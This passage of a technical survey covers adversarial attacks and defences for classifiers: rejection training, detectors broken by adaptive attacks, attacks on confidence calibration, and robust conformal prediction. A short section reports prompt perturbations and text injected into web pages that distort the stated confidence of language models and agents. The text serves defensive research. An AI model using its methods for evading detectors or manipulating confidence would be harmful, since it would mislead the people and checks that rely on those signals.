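$$\tilde y = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}$$

5. Update the network on the attacked half with these mixed targets, and on the other half with clean images and their ordinary labels.

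Here $f_k$ is the network's confidence in label $k$, and $\text{onehot}(y)$ puts all the probability on the true label.

The attack in step 2 raises the confidence in a wrong label, whereas the usual attack lowers the confidence in the true one. With ten labels, the usual attack could leave 1% on the true label and 11% on each of the others. This counts as an error for an ordinary classifier, but a classifier that rejects doubtful inputs would reject it. CCAT trains against attacks that produce confident wrong answers because only those answers get past the threshold.

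The exponent $\rho$ controls how quickly the target approaches a uniform distribution as the change grows, and Stutz and colleagues set it to 10. For a change one tenth of the limit, $\lambda = 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. With ten labels, the true one gets $0.35 + 0.65/10 \approx 0.41$ and each of the others gets about 0.065. For a change of half the limit, $\lambda$ is about 0.001, so the target is almost uniform. Without the clean images in step 5, the network would not learn to make confident predictions.

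After training, the defender sets a confidence threshold that accepts 99% of the clean images the network classifies correctly. This calculation uses no attacked images, so the defender doesn't have to guess what attacks will look like. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the threshold was about 0.6.

The fading target can also reduce the loss of accuracy on clean images. Suppose two images with different labels are exactly $\varepsilon$ apart, so that an attack on one can produce the other. Ordinary adversarial training then trains the network towards both labels for both images, and the network does best by giving both the more common label. CCAT trains the network to be uncertain on the attacked copies, so the labels of the clean copies determine its predictions and it can get both right. On CIFAR10, CCAT's error on clean images before any rejection was 10.1%, compared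 with 16.6% for adversarial training on the same mix of clean and attacked images.

Stutz and colleagues trained both kinds of network only on $\ell_\infty$ changes, then tested them on other types of change. An $\ell_1$ limit restricts the total size of the changes, and an $\ell_0$ limit restricts how many pixels change. In a frame attack, the attacker can do anything to a border two or three pixels wide. Both networks could reject inputs under the same 99% rule. The table gives the percentage of errors among images for which some version gets past the threshold, so lower is better. "AT" is adversarial training.

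| Attack | Digits, AT | Digits, CCAT | SVHN, AT | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR10, AT | CIFAR10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, as in training | 1.7 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| $\ell_\infty$, larger | 100.0 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| $\ell_2$ | 81.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| $\ell_1$ | 24.6 | 1.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| $\ell_0$ | 23.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
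| Frame | 73.7 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

On two of the three datasets, CCAT did somewhat worse than adversarial training against the attack used in training. It did better against every unseen attack, often by a wide margin, though it gained almost nothing against larger changes on CIFAR10. In another test, the attacker started from random noise and searched for an image the network would label confidently. CCAT rejected all of these images, while adversarial training accepted at least 75% of them.

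One detail of the SVHN result is a reason for caution. Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and counted an image as broken if any run succeeded. Combining all the runs raised the error rate from 52.1% for the best single run to 56.0% against adversarial training, and from 23.6% to 39.1% against CCAT. Stutz and colleagues concluded that CCAT was harder to attack. But when each new run keeps finding errors that the others missed, a better attack will probably find more.

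### Later tests of the method

Better attacks found more wrong answers from CCAT. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, tested it on CIFAR10 with thresholds that accepted 95% of correctly classified images. Under a standard 100-step attack, 51.7% of the answers CCAT gave were right. An attack that tried each wrong label in turn lowered this to 34.2%. Under the same attack, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, got 53.7% right with a simple confidence threshold.

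CCAT still did better than TRADES when nobody was attacking. It classified 92.4% of clean images correctly, compared with 86.1%, and 76.3% of images with artificial fog, compared with 63.5%. That would be useful to someone worried about bad weather, but Stutz and colleagues were seeking a different benefit.

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) designed attacks for each defence they tested. When they changed SVHN images by about twice the limit used in training, CCAT failed on 94.5% of images and adversarial training with a confidence threshold failed on 88.2%. In the original experiments, CCAT had performed far better than adversarial training on changes of nearly the same size. The two groups measured failure a little differently and used different thresholds, but Chen and colleagues attribute CCAT's poor results to their stronger attacks.

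CCAT kept its advantage on handwritten digits. After training with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and testing with changes of up to 0.4, CCAT failed on 24.5% of images and adversarial training failed on all of them. Neither group's main experiments included $\ell_1$, $\ell_0$ or frame attacks, so the evidence for CCAT's large gains against these depends on the attacks that Stutz and colleagues used. Running the newer attacks under those limits would be a fairly easy way to find out whether the gains are real.

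### Ten broken detectors

Stutz and colleagues knew that earlier attempts at rejection had failed. By 2017, several groups had given up on labelling attacked images correctly and were trying only to detect them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten detectors they took from seven recent papers. Some used a second neural network to detect attacks. Others tested for unusual statistics in the image or inside the network, or measured how the network responded to blurred or randomised input.

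Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was present. Against an attacker who knew everything about the defence, five added no robustness and three added a little. The other two helped only on simple datasets.

A detector that catches existing attacks can still fail against attacks designed to evade it. Grosse and colleagues gave a network an extra label for attacked images and trained it on examples of them. On handwritten digits, the retrained network detected 98.5% of the attacks that Carlini and Wagner had prepared against the original network. But when Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, treating the extra label as one more output to avoid, they succeeded on every image. The average change they needed, measured as a straight-line distance, rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

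When the detector was a separate network, they combined it with the classifier into a single function and attacked that. The function had to give the attack algorithm a useful gradient, and they warn that the most obvious choice of function often makes a defence look much stronger than it is. This helps explain why designers who did test their own detectors could miss the weakness. The detectors had learned to recognise examples made by particular attack algorithms, and an attacker can always write a new algorithm.

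### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Researchers kept proposing detectors after 2017, partly because detection sounds easier than classification. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that, if computing time does not matter, a detector that is robust to attacks of a given size can be turned into a classifier that is robust to attacks half that size.

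A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It works on an input $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the unchanged $x$ correctly and, for every change to $x$ of size up to $\varepsilon$, either gives the right label or rejects. Given such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and gives the right label for every change of size up to $\varepsilon/2$. This classifier handles an input $\hat x$ as follows.

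1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and output its label.

Suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to produce $\hat x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its label is right, because $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the search will find an accepted input, because the detector accepts $x$, which is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. The search might find some other input $x'$ first, but $x'$ is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, so it is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The detector gives no wrong labels within that distance, so the label of $x'$ is also right.

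Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender transmits 00000 for "no" and 11111 for "yes". If noise flips one to four bits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither valid word. If it flips only one or two, the receiver can also correct the message by choosing the nearer valid word. A code that detects four errors can therefore correct two. In Tramèr's proof, the original image corresponds to the valid word, the attack to the noise, and the search to the correction. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) applies error-correcting codes to classification and compares the method with CCAT.

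Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is right for every change up to $\varepsilon/2$, a detector for distance $\varepsilon$ can reject any input that has a differently labelled input within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. Suppose the attacker moves $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ and the detector accepts the result. The point halfway between $x$ and the attacked input is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels this midpoint correctly because it is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. The attacked input must have the same label as the midpoint, or the detector would have rejected the attacked input. The two-feature classifier with its band of rejected scores is a detector of this kind.

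### What fourteen detectors implied

The theorem gives a quick way to check a claim about a detector, by asking whether a classifier with the same accuracy at half the distance would be believable. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best one known.

Miller and colleagues, for example, claimed that their CIFAR10 detector was at least 75% accurate against $\ell_2$ changes of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, but the best known one reached only 30%. Raghuram and colleagues claimed that their detector worked on handwritten digits for changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could reasonably reject.

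Some of the 12 gaps were smaller. One detector implied 43% where the best classifier had 36%, and another implied 7% where it had 5%. But these estimates may understate the papers' claims. When a paper gave only separate rates, Tramèr added up the false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors as if they never overlapped.

Each of the 12 papers either contained an unnoticed major advance in robust classification or overestimated its detector. The theorem doesn't establish which is true, but Tramèr considers overestimation more likely, because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks and researchers had already broken many of the detectors.

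Certified defences are a better test of the theorem because nobody can overestimate their robustness. The best certified CIFAR10 classifier that Tramèr found had 39% accuracy for changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% for changes of up to 8/255. With both distances doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. This is the relationship the theorem predicts, even though researchers developed the two defences separately and the detector was fast enough to use.

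### What the theorem leaves open

Doubling the size of the change a model can withstand is still useful, because in many applications rejecting an attack is nearly as good as labelling it correctly. The best CIFAR10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79% accuracy when each colour value could change by up to 4 out of 255, and 59% when it could change by up to 10. If those measurements are right, the converse theorem implies that the same network can be made into a slow detector with 79% accuracy at 8 and 59% at 20.

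The bigger gap in the argument is computing time. Tramèr's classifier has to search every input near $\hat x$, which is intractable for a neural network. So a fast, reliable detector could exist even if nobody could build an equally fast classifier from it. Tramèr concedes this but replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computing into robustness. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked training images from CIFAR10 and falls short only on new ones, which suggests that robustness is limited by data rather than computing power. The theorem's construction needs no extra data, so a very good detector would still be a surprise.

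This is a reasonable argument about current methods, but it is not a proof. Researchers have constructed artificial problems where robust classification needs enormous amounts of computing, and the two sides differ mainly on whether real images are like this. A practical test would take a detector that has survived strong attacks, replace the exhaustive search with an approximate one, and measure the resulting classifier's robustness at half the distance. If it beat the best adversarially trained networks, extra computing at prediction time would be useful.

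Pang and colleagues give a different reason for optimism, which is that the network's confidence in the true label is, in principle, a perfect rejection score. When the network puts more than half of its confidence on one label, a threshold of one half on its confidence in the true label separates right answers from wrong ones. On attacked CIFAR10 images, one network was right 53.6% of the time without rejection, 57.2% with an ordinary confidence threshold, and 88.8% with a threshold on its confidence in the true label.

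Nobody knows the true label when the network is in use, so Pang and colleagues trained a second output to estimate this score. They argue that estimating it to a useful precision is about as hard as a classification problem with 20 labels. But they note that making the estimate robust amounts to training a certified classifier, which brings back the original difficulty. In their tests, the second output raised accuracy under a 100-step attack only slightly, from 57.3% to 58.2%, as one would expect from Tramèr's argument.

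The proof also relies on a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, but the usual measure of a patch attack, the number of neighbouring pixels covered, does not obey it. The theorem is of little use for the bird-or-bicycle contest either, because an attacker could submit a new photograph rather than a modified one.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2020), whom Chen and colleagues cite, studied this kind of unlimited attacker. Their guarantees hold for arbitrary test inputs if the learner receives those inputs, without labels, before deciding which to reject. This is practical for a bank that reviews a day's transactions overnight, but much less so for a car that has to respond to each road sign as it appears.

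### What a rejection costs

Most research on rejection does not count abstaining on an altered input as an error. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) follow this rule in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, where they prove that abstaining always involves a trade-off. They keep a classifier's boundary fixed and widen the region where it abstains. The classifier then makes fewer errors on altered inputs, because it abstains on some that it used to get wrong, but more errors on ordinary inputs, where they do count abstaining as an error. The result follows almost directly from these definitions. The size of the trade-off depends on how many ordinary inputs lie in the wider region, which varies with the data.

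Chen and colleagues object to the rule itself because if a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, someone may have to take over, even though the car could have read the sign correctly. They found that CCAT rejected only 1.8% of clean handwritten digits. But for 99.3% of the digits, it rejected at least one version altered by 0.02 or less per pixel, when the attacker was allowed changes of up to 0.4.

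This follows from CCAT's design. On SVHN, where the threshold was about 0.6, the training target falls below the threshold once the change exceeds about 6% of the limit, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. A network that matched its targets exactly would therefore reject almost every image that the attack algorithm changed, even if the change was far too small to affect an ordinary classifier's answer.

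Chen and colleagues penalize such rejections according to the size of the change to the input. Rejecting a clean input carries the same penalty as a wrong label, and the penalty for rejection stays the same or falls as the change gets larger. The attacker can then do harm by causing either a wrong label or a heavily penalized rejection.

Their own defence is an approximate version of Tramèr's detector. It starts with an adversarially trained network and runs a short attack (10 steps on CIFAR10 and 20 on handwritten digits) on every input. If this attack changes the label, the input is close to a boundary and the defence rejects it. The table gives the percentage of images on which each defence failed against attacks of the same size as those used in training.

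| Data and defence | All rejections of altered images free | Rejections of changes up to 5% of the limit count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, adversarial training with confidence threshold | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| Digits, CCAT | 16.8 | 92.6 |
| Digits, consistency check | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR10, adversarial training with confidence threshold | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| CIFAR10, CCAT | 72.3 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR10, consistency check | 43.3 | 43.3 |

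The penalty for rejection made CCAT almost useless and barely affected the other two defences. The consistency check did best in both columns, although it still failed on 43.3% of CIFAR10 images. On digits, it did worse than the plain confidence threshold when the penalty declined gradually over the whole range of changes, because it rejected many heavily changed images that the network could have labelled correctly.

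The two-feature classifier shows why no rejection rule avoids the trade-off. If it rejects scores between −1.2 and 1.2, it keeps the right answer for changes below 0.1 and never accepts a wrong one for changes up to 0.9. If it rejects only scores between −0.5 and 0.5, the two limits become one third and two thirds. They always add up to 1, which is twice the distance to the original boundary. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result and show that, for some simple datasets, no classifier with a reject option can do better. The defender can choose only how to split the total between the two limits, and the right split depends on whether a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

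Whether declining to answer helps also depends on what the attacker wants. A spammer gains little from having a message held for review, so a mail provider can tolerate a filter that declines to classify slightly altered spam. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign may be satisfied if the car declines to read it. Rejections also help an attacker who wants to overwhelm the reviewers. A service that handles a million inputs a day and rejects 1% of them already sends 10,000 to its staff. An attacker who can trigger rejections with tiny changes, or by lowering the model's confidence without changing the predicted label, can increase that number.

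## Attacks on the confidence score itself

Many decisions depend on a model's confidence as well as its label. A lender, for example, may approve everyone its model labels "will repay", but charge more interest when the model's confidence is lower. If borrowers who default repay nothing, the lender breaks even at 25% interest when the chance of repayment is 80%, and at about 5.3% when it is 95%. Applicants whose real chance is 80% but who raise the model's confidence to 95% get the lower rate, and the lender loses about 16 on every 100 it lends them. The attack doesn't change the label, so someone who monitors only the labels won't notice it.

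*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) uses credit lending to argue that attacks on confidence can do harm even when the labels are protected. Too much confidence across many applicants leads to unexpected defaults, and too little makes the lender's prices uncompetitive. An attacker might also want to shut the system down. Companies that monitor calibration may withdraw a model when its calibration figures look abnormal, and an attacker can make them look abnormal without changing any labels.

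In a medical example from *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024), an attacker who raises a model's confidence in a wrong diagnosis may lead a hospital to skip the review that would have caught the mistake.

### Two measures of confidence

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are right:

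$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. The version that uses only the predicted label is the average of $(c_n - z_n)^2$, where $z_n$ is the confidence in prediction $n$, and $c_n$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures. The table gives an example with ten predictions.

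| Predictions | Confidence | Right | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 4 (80%) | 10 points | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 5 | 60% | 3 (60%) | 0 | 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20 |

The ECE is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.05$, and the Brier score is $2.05/10 = 0.205$. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the scores are useful. If the model had reported 70% for all ten applicants, its ECE would be zero, because seven of the ten predictions are right. But the lender could no longer tell the safer applicants from the riskier ones, and the Brier score would be slightly worse at 0.21.

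### Four attacks and a ceiling

Obadinma and colleagues describe four attacks, all of which leave the predicted label unchanged and limit the change to the input. The underconfidence attack narrows the gap between the predicted label's score and the runner-up's. The overconfidence attack pushes the predicted label's score towards 100%. The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. The random confidence attack moves the score towards a random target chosen for each input. The resulting scores look less extreme but have little to do with whether the model is right.

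There is a limit to how much harm these attacks can do. Suppose a classifier with $K$ labels has accuracy $q$. The attacker can raise confidence in a wrong answer to 1, for a gap of 1. Confidence in a right answer cannot fall below $1/K$, because some other label would then have a higher score, so the gap there is at most $1 - 1/K$. Weighting the two gaps by how often they occur gives

$$(1-q)\times 1 + q\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

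An attack that leaves the labels unchanged cannot exceed this value, because averaging within a bin can cancel gaps but cannot increase them. With $q = 0.9$ and $K = 10$, the limit is 0.91, of which 0.81 comes from low confidence in right answers and 0.10 from high confidence in wrong ones.

The maximum miscalibration attack seems to require an attacker who already knows which answers are right. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an attack that avoids this requirement by assuming that high-confidence answers are right and low-confidence answers are wrong. After the attack, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one only 26% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores.

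Obadinma and colleagues based their black-box attacks on the Square query attack. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The network's accuracy stayed at 88.1% throughout.

| Attack | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.052 |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 0.540 |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 0.124 |
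| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 0.606 |
| Random confidence | 51.4% | 0.558 |

The overconfidence attack did the least harm because the network was already right most of the time. If every score is 100%, the ECE equals the error rate, about 0.12 here. The maximum miscalibration attack produced an ECE well below its ceiling of 0.99, partly because the researchers stopped it after 1,000 steps. However, half of the images needed no more than about 42 queries. On German traffic signs, the attack raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.419. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends the underconfidence and overconfidence attacks to networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

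Some detectors of ordinary attacks missed attacks on the confidence score. On CIFAR-100, SpectralDefense detected the standard Square attack with 98% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 65.5% on the maximum miscalibration version and 50.5% on the overconfidence version, about the same as guessing. It did better on traffic signs when the attacks used the network's gradients, with at least 93% accuracy.

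### How the defences did

Obadinma and colleagues then tested defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. The table gives their CIFAR-100 results. All the networks are versions of ResNet-50 except those in the last row, which are larger models from the RobustBench ranking.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
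| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| AAA | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Three RobustBench models | 62% to 69% | 0.137 to 0.190 | 0.209 to 0.248 |

Temperature scaling, a common way to fix calibration, divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen on clean data. It improved calibration on clean images but did nothing against the attack. Ordinary adversarial training helped more than training on the calibration attacks, but it also reduced accuracy more and used larger changes to the images, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of attack is better to train on.

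The two best results on ResNet-50 are less impressive than they look. AAA slightly alters the network's outputs to send query attacks in the wrong direction, and the test used a query attack. An attacker who has direct access to the network, or who adapts to the defence, might do much better.

Compression scaling moves all the confidence scores into the top three or four of fifteen bins, so no score falls below 80% or 73%, respectively. With a floor of 80% and an accuracy of 88%, no attack can raise the ECE above $0.88 \times 0.2 + 0.12 \times 1 \approx 0.30$. A model that gave every prediction a score of 88% would have an even lower ECE, but its scores would be useless for telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

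Compressing the scores is worthwhile only if right answers still tend to score higher than wrong ones after the attack. Obadinma and colleagues expect much of the original order to survive because raising confidence is harder than lowering it. Starting from 90% on CIFAR-100, their attack needed 8.5 queries on average to lower confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by the same amount. This is encouraging, but directly measuring how well the compressed scores separate right answers from wrong ones would provide better evidence than the ECE.

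### When an attack improves calibration

Emde and colleagues' ImageNet results show both a benefit and a drawback of adversarial training. They let the attacker change each colour value by at most 2 out of 255, but not the predicted label, and measured calibration error using bins with equal numbers of predictions. An attack that lowered the true label's score raised an ordinary network's calibration error from 3.70% to 47.23% without changing its accuracy.

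The adversarially trained network had a calibration error of 9.03% before any attack. The same attack raised it to 11.62%, and an attack that lowered confidence in the predicted label raised it to 13.54%, the highest of the four attacks tested. Adversarial training prevented most of the damage from attacks but worsened calibration on clean images. On CIFAR10, this harm outweighed the benefit, since the adversarially trained network had a calibration error of 20.69% on clean images, while the ordinary network reached only 18.79% under the worst attack.

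An attack that raised the adversarially trained ImageNet network's confidence lowered its calibration error from 9.03% to 0.91%, which would make sense if the network was underconfident. For example, if a network is right 64% of the time but its average confidence is 55%, an attack that adds 8 points to its confidence reduces the gap from 9 points to 1. The underconfidence probably comes from training on attacked images, which the network often gets wrong, so it learns to give lower scores overall. The defender may be able to correct much of this by rescaling the scores after training.

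### Certifying calibration

A certificate that the label will stay the same says nothing about how far the confidence can move. Emde and colleagues add limits on confidence using randomised smoothing, with a network that averages its confidence over noisy copies of the input. By a bound from Kumar and colleagues (2020), a change of length $R$ can move an average confidence of $z$ only to some $z'$ in the range

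$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z)-\frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \le z' \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z)+\frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $z = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $R = 0.32$, the confidence must stay between 0.74 and 0.97.

The worst possible Brier score follows directly. The attacker cannot change which answers are right, so the most harmful choice is the lowest allowed confidence $l_n$ for each right answer and the highest allowed confidence $u_n$ for each wrong one:

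$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{n\ \text{right}}(1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{n\ \text{wrong}}u_n^2\right]$$

The worst ECE is harder to find because gaps between confidence and correctness can cancel within a bin. Suppose there are three equal bins and two predictions, one right and one wrong. The attacker can set confidence between 55% and 75% for the right prediction, and between 50% and 65% for the wrong one. To maximise the Brier score, the attacker sets the right prediction to 55% and the wrong one to 65%. Both fall in the middle bin, where average confidence is 60% and accuracy is 50%, so the ECE is only 0.10. If the attacker instead sets the right prediction to 67%, that prediction moves into the top bin and the gaps no longer cancel. The ECE rises to $(0.33 + 0.65)/2 = 0.49$, even though confidence in the right prediction is now closer to 100%.

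The attacker therefore has to choose a bin for each prediction as well as a confidence. Emde and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

$$\max\; \frac{|G_1| + |G_2| + \dots + |G_M|}{N}$$

Here $G_m$ is the sum of $c_n - z_n$ over the predictions that the attacker puts in bin $m$. Each prediction must go into exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie within both that bin's limits and the prediction's certified limits.

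Trying every assignment is impractical for thousands of predictions, so Emde and colleagues use a numerical solver, which estimates the worst case without proving it. The solver finds an assignment that satisfies the constraints but not necessarily the worst one, so the true maximum could be higher. The confidence limits may also be wider than any real attack could reach, which would make the estimate too high.

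On CIFAR10, the estimated worst case for the best adversarially trained networks rose from 10.9% at a radius of 0.05 to 56.4% at a radius of 1. Further training against attacks on the ECE lowered the 56.4% to 47.1%, with similar certified accuracy. Further training against ordinary attacks lowered it to 51.7%, so about half of the improvement came from training for longer. On ImageNet, the gains were only one or two points.

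*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) uses neither smoothing nor retraining. For each bin, it adds the calibration gap on clean data, an allowance for sampling error, and an estimate of how far an attack could move the confidence. This last estimate uses the gradient at the original input, but the gradient may be steeper nearby, so the sum is not a guaranteed limit. In tests on medical images similar to those used to set the bounds, the bounds held in 90% to 99% of bins. They were also loose, differing from the measured gap by an average of 32 to 50 percentage points for two of the networks. On images from a different distribution, they held much less often.

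### Confidence that language models put into words

Users can ask a language model to state its confidence along with its answer, such as "B, 80%". In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested whether small changes to a prompt could lower this number. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, which are now old models.

The attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30%, but the typical effect was smaller. Two methods of rewording questions lowered it by 5.8 and 7.6 percentage points on average. They also changed 22% and 42% of the correct answers, although they targeted only the confidence score. Most of the defences tested were ineffective or made things worse.

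The confidence score was often a poor sign of whether the answer had changed. In one test on medical questions, typing errors lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence only from 89.1% to 84.3%, but changed 98% of its originally correct answers. This failure differs from the image attacks, which change the confidence but not the label.

*Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tests models that choose an action after reading a page. Good calibration on ordinary pages did not carry over to pages where an attacker had inserted text. With one kind of inserted text, the models were right 36.6% of the time, but their average confidence was 76.0%.

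### Whether robust labels are enough

Researchers disagree about whether making labels robust also makes confidence reliable, or whether confidence needs its own defence. In principle, robust labels don't guarantee reliable confidence, since a model's ECE can reach $1 - q/K$ even if no attacker can change any of its labels. But the two may go together in practice, because training a network to resist label attacks also tends to limit how far an attacker can move its scores.

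Some evidence links adversarial robustness to less overconfidence. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks tended to be overconfident on easy-to-attack inputs and almost perfectly calibrated on hard-to-attack ones, although the pattern was weaker on ImageNet. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared robust networks with ordinary versions of them. The robust networks were consistently less overconfident, but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

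Whether adversarial training improves calibration depends partly on which models researchers compare. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reproduced the improvement on a small group of similar networks, where the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.272 with ordinary training and 0.088 with adversarial training. Across a broad and varied set of models, however, adversarial training made calibration worse. Lowering confidence helps an overconfident network but can make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

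Poor calibration can also make labels look more robust than they are. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that some models with extreme confidence levels seemed to resist attacks, but much of this resistance disappeared once the attacker rescaled the models' confidence scores. Comparisons that omit this rescaling could overstate a model's robustness.

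In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) studied a related question with simple classifiers and no attackers. They define the robustness of a prediction as how wrong the learned probabilities could be before the prediction changes. Suppose a model gives two patients the same diagnosis with 80% confidence, but 10% of patients share the first patient's symptoms and only 0.1% share the second's. In the model, the joint probability of the symptoms and the most likely diagnosis exceeds that of the symptoms and the next most likely diagnosis by 0.06 for the first patient and 0.0006 for the second. A much smaller error in the model could therefore change the second patient's diagnosis, even though the confidence is the same.

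Detavernier and De Bock compared an uncertainty measure with a robustness measure by rejecting the least reliable predictions first and averaging the accuracy of the rest over all rejection rates. Neither measure was better overall. The uncertainty measure scored 0.890 and the robustness measure 0.928 on one set of student records, but they scored 0.930 and 0.907 on census data. Combining the two rankings usually gave the best result or came close. Detavernier and De Bock distinguish their kind of robustness from the adversarial kind, so these results give only indirect support to the view that confidence and robustness measure different things.

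Emde and colleagues found more direct evidence of a conflict. The smoothed networks with more certified labels tended to have better certified calibration at small radii but worse certified calibration at large radii. This may be because a wide margin between the top two scores makes a label easier to certify but can also make the network overconfident.

On balance, robust labels help a lender who sets prices by confidence, but they are not enough. It is less clear how much more the lender needs to do. Some of the poor calibration of robust models is underconfidence, which rescaling on clean data might fix with little effort. A good test would rescale the confidence scores of a wide range of robust models, then attack those scores with full knowledge of the rescaling. It should measure both the ECE and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so that a model cannot do well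 by giving every answer the same score.

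## Prediction sets that keep their guarantee under attack

A model can also indicate uncertainty by giving several possible labels. A prediction set is a set of labels built to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The set might be "cat or fox" for a blurred photograph and just "cat" for a clear one. Conformal prediction builds such sets from the outputs of any classifier and guarantees the chosen probability even if the classifier's confidence is badly calibrated. This guarantee fails under attack, but researchers have found several ways to restore it, each with its own drawbacks.

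### Split conformal prediction

The usual version, split conformal prediction, sets aside labelled examples that the model did not train on. Suppose there are 99 of these calibration examples and the user accepts an error rate of 10%.

1. For each calibration example, compute a score that is high when the model has little confidence in the true label. A common choice is 1 minus that confidence.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
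3. For a new input, compute the same score for every possible label. The set consists of the labels that score no higher than the threshold.

With $n$ calibration examples and an error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, counting from the smallest. For 99 examples and an error rate of 0.1, that position is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, the set contains every label with at least 30% confidence.

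The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new input are equally likely to have come in any order. Together with the 99 calibration scores, the score of the new input's true label makes 100, and it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is among the 90 smallest with 90% probability, and in that case the true label is in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a poor model will produce larger sets.

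An attacker breaks exchangeability by changing the new input while leaving the calibration examples unchanged. The attack raises the true label's score, making it more likely to rank near the top. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) found that an attack on CIFAR10 reduced coverage, the share of inputs whose prediction set contains the true label, from 90% to about 30%.

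### Widening the set

Gendler and colleagues began the repair by asking how far an attack can move the score. If no allowed change can raise it by more than $M$, the defender can use the set

$$C(\tilde x) = \{\,y : S(\tilde x, y) \le Q + M\,\}$$

where $\tilde x$ is the attacked input, $S$ is the score and $Q$ is the ordinary threshold. A true label that scored at most $Q$ before the attack scores at most $Q + M$ afterwards, so it stays in the set whichever attack algorithm the attacker uses.

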